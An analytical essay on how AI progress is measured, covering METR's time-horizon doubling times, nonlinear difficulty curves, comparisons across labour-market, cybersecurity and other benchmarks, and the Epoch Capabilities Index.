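A benchmark with tasks of a minute to an hour would be useful for the first 12 months, when the horizon doubles six times, or once every 2 months. A benchmark with tasks of half an hour to four hours would cover months 8 to 20, when it doubles three times, or once every 4 months. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that progress had slowed to half its earlier rate, although ability rose steadily.

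The two benchmarks can also give different doubling times over the same months. A second kind of work might follow the same conversion from time to difficulty, but with agents three units of ability behind. Between months 12 and 20, agents gain two units of ability in both kinds of work. Their horizon in the first goes from 64 to 256 minutes, a doubling every 4 months, while their horizon in the second goes from 1 minute to 32, a doubling every 1.6 months.

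The usual checks would miss this. A straight line fitted to all six points has an R² of 0.93, but its doubling time of 2.4 months is wrong for every part of the series. Checking the human times would not help either, because in this example they contain no error.

### Why METR's chart hardly changes

The flat stretch seems to have distorted METR's chart very little, although the best systems passed through those lengths in 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by plotting Model 2's ability estimates, θ, in place of horizons. An ability score has no natural unit, so they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The result was almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. For horizons spread evenly between 3.5 minutes and 12 hours, that would leave a typical difference of about 10%. Model 2's own horizons were visibly further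 from METR's.

The difference comes from how each method converts ability to horizon. In the shared-slope logistic model, the logarithm of the horizon is θ/β. Model 2 must also invert f to find the task length whose difficulty is θ/β. Without that step, Model 2 gives nearly the same answer as the logistic model. Treating f as a straight line barely distorts the ability estimates, because they depend on results across the whole suite and f is flat over only part of it.

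METR's figures for systems in the 2-to-15-minute range are therefore doubtful as time horizons, meaning the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time. They are still sound as a ranking of the systems by ability, with sensible gaps between them. Nguyen and Fithian say that if f is non-linear, the logistic estimates should not be called time horizons, though they may still be valuable as measures of ability.

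The flat stretch is unlikely to have created the apparent acceleration in progress around 2024. On METR's original suite, the record rose about sevenfold from GPT-4 to o1, which took 21 months, and about sevenfold again from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, which took less than 12. If METR's figures track ability, then ability grew by a similar amount in both periods, but nearly twice as fast in the second. If the figures are instead accurate horizons, much of the first gain came from crossing the flat stretch, which took little added ability, so the growth of ability sped up even more than the chart suggests.

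A separate analysis also supports a roughly linear relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time over the full range. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from AI models' successes and failures alone, using an item response model that also covered several other benchmarks. When they compared these estimates with the human times, the linear fit had an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

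Liu and colleagues used this relationship to predict human times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with recorded human solving times. For 92% of the challenges, the prediction was between half and twice the actual time. Without using human times for every benchmark, they also estimated a doubling time of about six months, which is close to METR's long-run figure.

Liu and colleagues' result does not rule out a flat stretch, because they fitted a straight line without testing for bends. The tasks run from seconds to many hours, and over such a range a straight line can fit well overall while being wrong in one section. In the invented example, difficulty and log time have an R² of 0.93 even though doublings in the middle are four times easier than the rest. The result therefore supports human time as a rough scale of difficulty across the whole suite, but does not establish whether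 every doubling is equal.

### Tasks longer than a day

The flat stretch now matters mostly for earlier agents, because the best agents' horizons are far beyond 30 minutes. A bend at the long end would matter more for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the straight relationship to continue past 30 hours, where METR's January 2026 suite ends. If the curve flattened again, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability. If it steepened, horizons would appear to stall. A logistic model would not reveal either change, because it assumes a straight line. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 comes from a newer suite, so the shape of the old curve may not apply to it.

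Some forecasts depend heavily on whether each successive doubling is harder or easier than the last. The timelines model from AI Futures, a forecasting group, sets this with a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". METR noted in January that changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value.

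Better data will be hard to get, because most of the human times for the longest tasks are experts' estimates. Suppose experts estimated that a set of 15-hour tasks would take 30 hours. Agents would succeed on them more often than expected for 30-hour tasks, and the curve would flatten between 15 and 30 hours only because the estimates were wrong. An analyst who finds a bend at the long end should check whether it remains without the tasks whose times were estimated, but METR has timed people on so few long tasks that the result will be weak evidence.

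### Whether any scale has equal intervals

Correcting for f makes equal steps on the chart equal in ability, as the statistical model defines it. Gregory Lewis, a critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that this does not solve the problem, because no existing scale of AI capability has intervals with a fixed meaning. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. We would need a similar scale for AI capability to say that it is growing exponentially or slowing down.

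Lewis distinguishes how a score relates to what the test measures from how what the test measures relates to what people care about. Both relationships can be rough and still support a ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But it doesn't follow that the first person is 50% better, or that the gap between them equals the gap between people who score 4 and 2. Claims about sizes and rates need both relationships to be very precise, and neither is for AI benchmarks.

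The same objection applies to item response models. They assume a particular S-shaped curve between ability and success, usually the logistic, and the distances between agents on the ability scale depend on that choice. Other curves can fit the same data about as well and give different distances. Even if the logistic assumption is right, a one-unit increase in ability only multiplies the odds of passing a given test item by a fixed factor. No statistical model can determine from the test results how much that adds to an agent's skill at software engineering.

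Lewis starts from the scores used to calculate time horizons. On METR's suite, each additional six percentage points in a model's overall score corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon. The conversion reflects the real lengths of the tasks, but Lewis suggests that it may be more a fact about people than about AI. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for them, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of the time a more able person takes. A maths student might need an hour for a problem that would take a schoolchild months, but few people would describe the student as hundreds of times more capable. METR's data provides some support for this. METR found that differences in how long people take on the same task are well described as multiplying its length by a random factor.

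Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes between these two releases would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion, but steady doubling then means linear progress rather than exponential. The data don't determine which scale is right for capability.

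Lewis also offers a different explanation for the 2024 speed-up, which the ability estimates above cannot rule out. METR's suite combines very short single-step tasks with longer ones that need many steps. If an agent must get every step of a long task right, as Ord proposed, a small gain in reliability at each step produces a large gain on the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and at 95% it completes 60%. Longer tasks would then separate agents more sharply, and steady improvement would look faster once agents had mastered the short tasks. Model 2 gives all tasks the same sharpness, so this apparent speed-up would show up in its estimates as a real increase in ability. Testing the idea would require a model in which sharpness varies by task, an option that METR listed in March but had not tried.

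The objection is right about capability in general, but it affects some claims about human time much less than others. Unlike a point on an exam, an hour of work has a meaning outside the test. Time has a true zero, and two hours are twice as long as one. A rise in agents' 50% horizon on METR's tasks from one hour to two therefore describes a change in which tasks they can complete, whether or not their capability doubled. METR defends the measure on similar grounds, as an intuitive comparison with people that covers several orders of magnitude. A rise from seconds to hours shows a large change in what agents can do, even if no one can say how much their capability has changed.

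Most of the criticism also leaves the flat stretch unaffected. If 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are equally hard for agents, they remain equally hard when the difficulty scale is stretched or compressed, so the claim that human time predicts little in that range does not depend on equal intervals. Comparisons between two ranges where difficulty does rise are less secure. Whether the step from 1 hour to 4 hours is as large as the step from 4 hours to 16 depends on the choice to measure difficulty in log-odds, and another scale could make either step larger.

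Two doubling times are safest to compare when they cover the same range of task lengths, because any bend in the curve then affects both. When the ranges differ, an analyst can check whether the same systems' success rates at a fixed task length, such as one hour, improved by similar amounts on both benchmarks. If they did, a difference between the doubling times is more likely to come from the task-length scale than from the pace of progress.

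## Comparing trends between kinds of work

A difference between two doubling times may mean that agents are improving faster at one kind of work than at another, but it can also come from the tasks, the human completion times or the shape of the success curve. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, from mathematics competitions to self-driving. It relied almost entirely on scores that others had published, and found or estimated how long each benchmark's tasks take people.

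| Kind of work | Benchmark | Source of human times | 50% horizon, mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's original suite | Mostly timed attempts | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | One researcher's usual times for easy, medium and hard problems | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Mathematics | Mock AIME, MATH | An exam's time limit; one researcher's attempts at 28 questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months on Mock AIME |
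| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' times for each question | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Lengths of demonstrations and recorded sessions | 40 to 100 times shorter than above | Similar to software |
| Self-driving | Tesla FSD | Distance between driver takeovers, at assumed speeds | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | Video-MME | Length of the video | None | None |

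The ranges in the table cover the software, mathematics and science benchmarks as a group. METR's suite falls in the middle, so the rapid growth measured on it was not limited to tasks METR had written. None of the trends was clearly slower than exponential.

Most of these benchmarks involve answering questions rather than carrying out a long project. For self-driving, METR counted an hour of driving without a takeover as success at a one-hour task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, on average every k minutes, the 50% horizon is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k minutes, by the same reasoning as Ord's half-life model.

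### Estimating a horizon from a total score

When scores were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted a success curve much as it does for its own suite. It also allowed for guessing, so on a multiple-choice question with four options, for example, the curve falls to 25% instead of zero.

For many benchmarks, METR had only a total score, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. It therefore assumed the average steepness from its own suite, where each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve's predictions, averaged over all the tasks' human times, matched the published score.

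The assumed steepness can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes 30 minutes and a model scores 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If each doubling of human time divides the odds by 1.8, the model's horizon is 2.3 doublings above 30 minutes, or about two and a half hours, but if each doubling divides them by 4, the horizon is an hour. LiveCodeBench has a much steeper curve than METR's suite, and when METR tried the shortcut there, the horizons grew too fast. The shortcut worked better on METR's own suite, where its estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

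The human times were often rough as well. For Mock AIME, practice papers for a US mathematics competition, METR started from an exam with 15 questions and a 180-minute limit, and assumed that the hardest question takes five times as long as the easiest. That implies about 5 minutes for the easiest question and 24 for the hardest. METR then adjusted these times for how often a strong competitor would get each question right, which it estimated at 98% for the easiest and 10% for the hardest. The adjusted time is the total that people would spend, one after another, until somebody succeeded. It is still about 5 minutes for the easiest question but about four hours for the hardest.

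This adjustment affects the growth rate as well as the level. A model that progresses from the easiest question to the hardest gains 2.3 doublings with the unadjusted times and 5.6 with the adjusted ones. Without the adjustment, Mock AIME's three-month doubling time would be roughly seven months. METR did not make this adjustment to the times in its own suite. The evidence that mathematics was improving faster than software in mid-2025 is therefore very weak.

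### Why video understanding has no time horizon

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. On Video-MME, a multiple-choice test about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Between one and 45 minutes, each doubling of video length divides the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.15. By METR's extrapolation, the model's accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. A time horizon that long would be misleading, because the model gets almost a fifth of the questions wrong even on videos under two minutes.

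METR tested whether video length predicts difficulty poorly because long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. It used CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with notes on which parts of the video a viewer needs to see. The length of the relevant footage also barely predicted difficulty, if it did at all. For GPT-4o-mini, each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise.

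METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question about a video does not grow with the video's length. A question may require finding two or three moments in an hour of footage, and a person with a video player can skip to them. Longer software projects, by contrast, usually have more steps that can go wrong.

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the time a task takes humans reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28. Price also failed as a substitute for time on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much a job paid.

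### Labour-market tasks

The shortest doubling time for any broad kind of work comes from a study in which how long a task takes people predicts AI success almost as poorly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to write short, self-contained examples of each. The July 2026 revision covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

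People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would find the answer at least minimally sufficient without edits, and 60% of the 60,845 ratings were 7 or more. The human times also came from the raters, who reported how long the task would take, with a median of 2.75 hours.

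Mertens and colleagues found that a model's odds of success fall by a factor of only 1.3 when a task takes humans ten times as long, compared with 2.9 in their reanalysis of Kwa and colleagues' data. With the smaller drop, a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would still succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. The paper calls this pattern a rising tide, in which models improve at tasks of every length together. When success falls steeply with task length, it calls the pattern crashing waves, in which models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of some length to nearly always succeeding.

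For the best models between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the implied doubling time was 2.7 months, with what they describe as comparatively tight 90% confidence bands. Taken at face value, this is faster than METR's software trend for the same years. But a doubling time depends on the curve's steepness as well as on how much the models improved:

doubling time = 0.301 × s / g

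Here s is the fall in the log-odds of success for a tenfold increase in human time, g is the monthly gain in log-odds on tasks of a fixed length, and 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. If s is close to zero, even a tiny improvement greatly increases the task length at which the success rate is 50%. Mertens and colleagues point this out and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

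The ranking reverses when progress is measured by the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. On the labour-market tasks, where s is 0.27 and the doubling time is 2.7 months, the odds grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On METR's suite, the doubling time is four months and each doubling of task length changes the odds by a factor of 1.8, so the odds grew nearly sixfold a year. With the flatter curve that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, the odds still grew 2.6-fold a year. Their curve is probably flatter than METR's because it combines strong and weak models. If the labour-market curve had been as steep as either of these two, the same gains in odds would have given a doubling time of 11 to 20 months.

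The study's revisions show how unstable the doubling time is. The first version, from March 2026, used about 17,000 ratings and estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months. The July revision shortened that by 29%. Its estimates of how long the failure rate takes to halve fell by only 9% to 14%, to between 2.2 and 2.8 years. When the quality standard is raised to answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time falls to 1.6 months, but the time the failure rate takes to halve rises to between 3.2 and 4.5 years. The failure rate is also an imperfect measure, because it hardly changes while success is still rare.

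Errors in the human times could explain some of the flatness. If raters misjudge how long tasks take, short and long tasks get mixed up, which flattens the curve and shortens the estimated doubling time without any change in the models. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference from METR's data, but Barry's figures for METR's expert estimates imply a typical error of about a factor of two. Disagreement between raters over quality also flattens the curve, but it hides improvement by a similar proportion, so it affects the doubling time less. It also makes the odds of success appear to grow too slowly.

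Mertens and colleagues suggest that the curve is flat because real work is varied, whereas software engineering tasks are more deterministic. But their curve is almost as flat for computing and mathematical jobs alone, where a tenfold increase in human time divides the odds by 1.34. The format of the test may therefore matter more than the occupation. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words, without opening files or consulting anyone. The test probably left out much of what makes a week-long job harder than an hour-long one, such as gathering information and keeping many parts consistent.

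In 11 of the 22 job families, including law and most health care, the researchers could not distinguish the relationship between human time and model success from zero. Under the rule METR used to exclude video, these tasks should not have a time horizon, because doubling the human time divides the odds of success by only about 1.08. The study is good evidence that models were improving across many kinds of office work, but its 2.7-month figure should not go on a chart beside METR's software trend.

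### Cybersecurity

Offensive cybersecurity, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, is better suited to the method. The tasks resemble METR's, a program can usually check whether an attempt succeeded, and several groups have estimated the trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the latest doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reported the results of a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. Peters (2025) had earlier applied METR's method to five existing benchmarks in an individual project, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*.

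| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Tasks | Source of human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About five years to mid-2025 | Five benchmarks, half a second to 25 hours | Mostly estimates made with AI help | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | From 2019 | 291 tasks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | From 2024 | The same | The same | 5.7 months |
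| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | From late 2024 | AISI's own suite, up to 12 hours | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 4.7 months |

AISI's figure is the only one in the table with a published range. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result does not depend on a single strong release. This range is narrower than a full confidence interval would be, because AISI kept the tasks and human times fixed. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those.

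Three months before the February estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. These trends rest on few models, so estimates can change this much in a short time, and older summaries can become outdated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, states that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, but AISI's later estimate for cyber tasks is faster.

The time horizons themselves are much less consistent than their growth rates. Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus found about 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. Combining the two studies into one trend would give almost five doublings in about seven months, or one every six weeks, a rate neither study supports.

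Differences in human times probably explain much of that jump. Many of Peters's tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams race to break into a system, and one of the main benchmarks used the first successful team's time for each task. Peters agreed in a LessWrong discussion that these record times could help explain why the cyber horizons were so much shorter than METR's software horizons. Peters later added in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that each model had only one attempt per task, and that all the longer tasks came from competitions, which cover a narrow range of real offensive work.

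The token limit matters as much as the human times. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit was raised from two million to ten million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on cybersecurity tasks with the two-million-token limit, so the difference is poor evidence that the model was worse at cybersecurity.

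A token limit can also make the measured trend slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the larger budget had left the horizons of early 2024 unchanged, Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time since then would be about 4 months instead of 5.7. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and says this understates what models can do. It keeps the limit because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

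Even with the limit, models had nearly exhausted AISI's suite by spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new pace or an isolated jump. Because the models almost never failed long tasks, AISI also could not determine how long a task they could complete reliably.

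AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many connected steps. On a 32-step corporate network, the average number of steps completed with ten million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, as AISI reported. Steps can't be converted directly into a doubling time, because some take an expert much longer than others. Even the human time for the whole attack is uncertain. AISI first estimated it at 14 hours, but put it at roughly 20 in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

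KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by December 2026, two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which had no deliberately planted flaw. This shows that progress continued after the spring, but one solved range is not enough to tell whether the doubling time changed.

### Why one kind of work looks faster than another

The effects of developers' training effort and automatic checking are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can score each attempt. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier to improve on than real work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that programs can score but that developers have probably not trained for. Automatic checking may therefore make rapid progress possible but not be enough to cause it.

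The labour-market tasks had no automatic check, and success rates on them rose slowly. This fits the idea that models improve faster at work that can be checked automatically, but the study also used a different test format and human raters, so it can't isolate the effect of automatic checking. A cleaner experiment would test the same models on two sets of similar tasks, one scored by a program and one by experts, and compare the gains over time.

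The choice of benchmarks also introduces bias. METR notes that researchers may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make the published trends faster than the trends for work in general. It also says that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that its nine benchmarks hardly test.

Interface problems usually affect the level of horizons more than their growth rate. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so an agent could plan a task correctly and still fail to carry it out. But horizons were also far shorter on WebArena than for software, even though WebArena gives agents the text of a web page, which makes precise clicking less important. Poor clicking probably explains only part of the gap. If developers fixed an interface problem,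 horizons would probably jump and then grow more slowly again, and a trend fitted across the jump would overstate the lasting growth rate.

The starting level matters too. If computer-use horizons were fifty times shorter than software horizons in mid-2025, they would have been about two minutes, which is where the flat stretch in METR's own suite begins. If computer use has a similar stretch, its horizons could have grown very quickly from there even if agents' ability improved no faster than in software.

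Errors in the human times affect some of these trends more than others. To allow for human failures, METR assumed that every computer-use task takes 1.4 times as long as its demonstration. Because the factor is the same for every task, it changes the level of the trend but not its slope. The adjustment for Mock AIME was uneven, so it can also change the slope.

### Which differences in slope hold up

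The best-matched comparison is between cybersecurity and software. AISI recalculated METR's software trend at the same 80% success rate and for roughly the same period, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, compared with 4.7 for its own cyber tasks. Leaving out one model can move the cyber figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the data do not show that agents were improving faster at either kind of work. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is longer, but its start date and token limit could account for the difference.

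The gap between Tesla's progress and the software trend is much too large to be noise. Over two years, a 20-month doubling time gives 1.2 doublings, while a 4-month one gives 6. If Tesla's true trend matched the software trend, the driving data would have to understate two years' improvement by a factor of 28. Some distortion is likely because drivers choose when to use the system and when to take over, but hardly that much. The result applies only to Tesla's product, not to self-driving in general, because METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead and Waymo did not publish the data needed for a comparison.

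The evidence that AI agents are far behind at computer use is stronger than the evidence that they are improving at it about as fast as at software. METR had only total scores for OSWorld, so its estimate of the doubling time depends on how steeply it assumed success rates fall as tasks get longer. If they actually fall half as steeply, the same rise in scores would mean twice as many doublings, and the doubling time would be half as long. Growth in computer use could therefore have been considerably faster or slower than in software, so the estimate that it was two years behind in mid-2025 is not enough to predict how long catching up would take.

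## Comparing a time horizon with an index built from many benchmarks

Like METR's estimate for OSWorld, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is calculated from total scores, but it does not require data on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI also estimates each benchmark's steepness from the scores instead of assuming it. This lets Epoch AI use far more benchmarks than METR can. Because the index has no external unit, comparing it with a time horizon requires a conversion, which is less reliable than it looks.

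### How overlapping benchmarks form one scale

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but a typical model has scores on only a minority of them. New models get nearly everything right on the old benchmarks, and old models get almost nothing right on the new ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. This is the item response formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

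The slope determines how much ability a gain in score represents. WeirdML and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

The table uses invented scores to show how overlap links an old benchmark to a new one. The old benchmark has a slope of 0.1.

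| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | No score |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 94% | 50% |
| D | No score | 94% |

In the formula, the log-odds of a score equal the slope times the difference between ability and difficulty. The old benchmark has a slope of 0.1. A's odds on it are even and B's are 4 to 1, so B is (ln 4)/0.1, or 13.9 points, above A. C's odds are 16 to 1, which puts C another 13.9 points above B. On the new benchmark, C's odds are four times B's, so that benchmark's slope must also be 0.1. D's odds there are 16 times C's, so D is 27.7 points above C and about 55 above A, although A and D have no benchmark in common.

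This chain depends heavily on the new benchmark's slope. If C had scored 80% on it instead of 50%, the slope would be 0.2, and D would be only 35 points above A. The real index has more overlap, so each score matters less. But errors in the slopes of many new benchmarks would still distort the distance between old and new models.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates, and gives each model a 90% credible interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

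The formula fixes only relative distances, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had chosen 130 and 170, every yearly gain would be twice as large. Epoch AI therefore warns in its *FAQ* that a slope's size means nothing by itself, though a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and repeats the fit. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 in one published dataset and 153.3 in a later one, a difference equal to about a month of recent progress.

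### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI tested for a change of pace using the 17 record holders among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines joined at a bend and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
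| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bent line fitted better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily its extra parameters were penalized. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That divides the doubling time by 1.4, so a doubling time of seven months would become five.

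The early part of the index series is the least reliable. The record rose by about 17 points between the end of December 2021 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, but by fewer than two in the next 13 months. The figure of 8.3 points a year is an average of this fast period and the near standstill that followed, and the estimates for the fast period are based on models with few benchmark scores. GPT-3.5, for example, has an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI advised caution about estimates from before 2023.

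The April date is also five months before the first reasoning model. That may be a side effect of requiring the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, a continuous line has to steepen before the jump to reach the later points. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and got 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

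### Converting points into doublings

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to the FAQ. If the index grows by g points a year, the equivalent doubling time in months is

12 × 5/g

| Trend in the index | Points a year | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Record holders before April 2024 | About 8 | 7.5 months |
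| Record holders after April 2024 | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 10 months |
| Reasoning models | 14 | 4.3 months |

The first two results are close to METR's long-run figure of seven months and its November 2026 figure of 3.6 months. Part of this agreement results from the conversion method, so it is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be. The 5 points come from comparing the two measures over the same years, so converting the index's average growth in those years must give roughly METR's average doubling time. Any two steadily rising quantities would agree after such a conversion.

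The rule does fit the data it came from. Epoch AI's page on the acceleration lists an index score and a horizon on METR's original suite for 26 models, and a straight line through them gives one doubling of the horizon for every 4.8 index points. The index did not include METR's tasks at its launch, so the close relationship is evidence that models that do well on many benchmarks also complete longer software tasks.

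For a single model, though, the conversion is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and sometimes by much more:

| Model | Index score | Horizon on METR's original suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |

The size of the speed-up is a better test of whether the two series agree, because the conversion does not make it the same in both. If 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the index implies that the doubling time fell from 7.2 months to 3.9. If METR's time horizons also doubled every 3.9 months after the speed-up, a 40% acceleration would mean that they doubled every 5.4 months before it. The interval for the index's speed-up includes 40%, so the two series are compatible, but they agree more clearly on whether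 progress sped up than on how much.

The number of index points per doubling of the time horizon also depends on METR's task suite. GPT-5 scores 24.2 points higher than GPT-4 on the index. Its horizon is 4.7 doublings longer on TH1 and 5.9 doublings longer on TH1.1, which gives 5.2 points per doubling on TH1 and 4.1 on TH1.1. At 4.1 points per doubling, a gain of 15.5 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every 3.2 months instead of every 3.9. An analyst who converts the index to a time horizon should use horizons from a single suite and name it.

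### Converting scores above the fitted range

The 26 models behind the 4.8-point figure have scores up to about 150 and horizons under five hours. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 162.5. If GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon of 214 minutes is the starting point, a gain of 12.5 points implies a horizon of about 20 hours at 5 points per doubling, 31 hours at 4 points and 15 hours at 6. METR considers TH1.1 unreliable above 16 hours, so these results cannot be checked against it. METR's 27-hour estimate from November cannot be used for the check either, because it comes from TH2.

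The number of horizon doublings per index point need not stay constant. The index covers many kinds of question, while METR's suite is mostly software. If developers concentrate on software, each point gained on the index will come with more doublings than before. Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics alone, and the software version would be a more natural comparison for METR's horizons.

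Forecasters still convert index scores into time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. When Naam matched models at an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate from its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Conversion error could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points on the index, which is more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Differences between benchmark tasks and everyday work are a more likely cause.

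### Whether both speed-ups share one artefact

Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day, so benchmarks change as models do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this could have produced the 2024 speed-up in both measures. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects those models are best at. As such benchmarks make up more of the index, the "general" ability it measures becomes closer to reasoning ability, and models that are strong at reasoning appear to rise above the old trend.

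The slopes fit this account. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The ratio rose to about 2 when Lewis removed the part of the fitting method that pulls the slopes towards a common value.

Steeper benchmarks do not create a speed-up by themselves, because the formula adjusts for slope. In the invented example above, doubling the new benchmark's slope halved the ability that a given change in log-odds represented. But if the fit underestimates the difference in slopes, it overstates gains on new benchmarks relative to gains on old ones. If the true ratio of slopes is 2 and the index uses 1.5, for example, the overstatement is a third. If all the progress before the bend came from old benchmarks and all the progress after it from new ones, correcting that error would reduce the speed-up from 85% to about 39%, which is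 still about as large as the one in METR's series.
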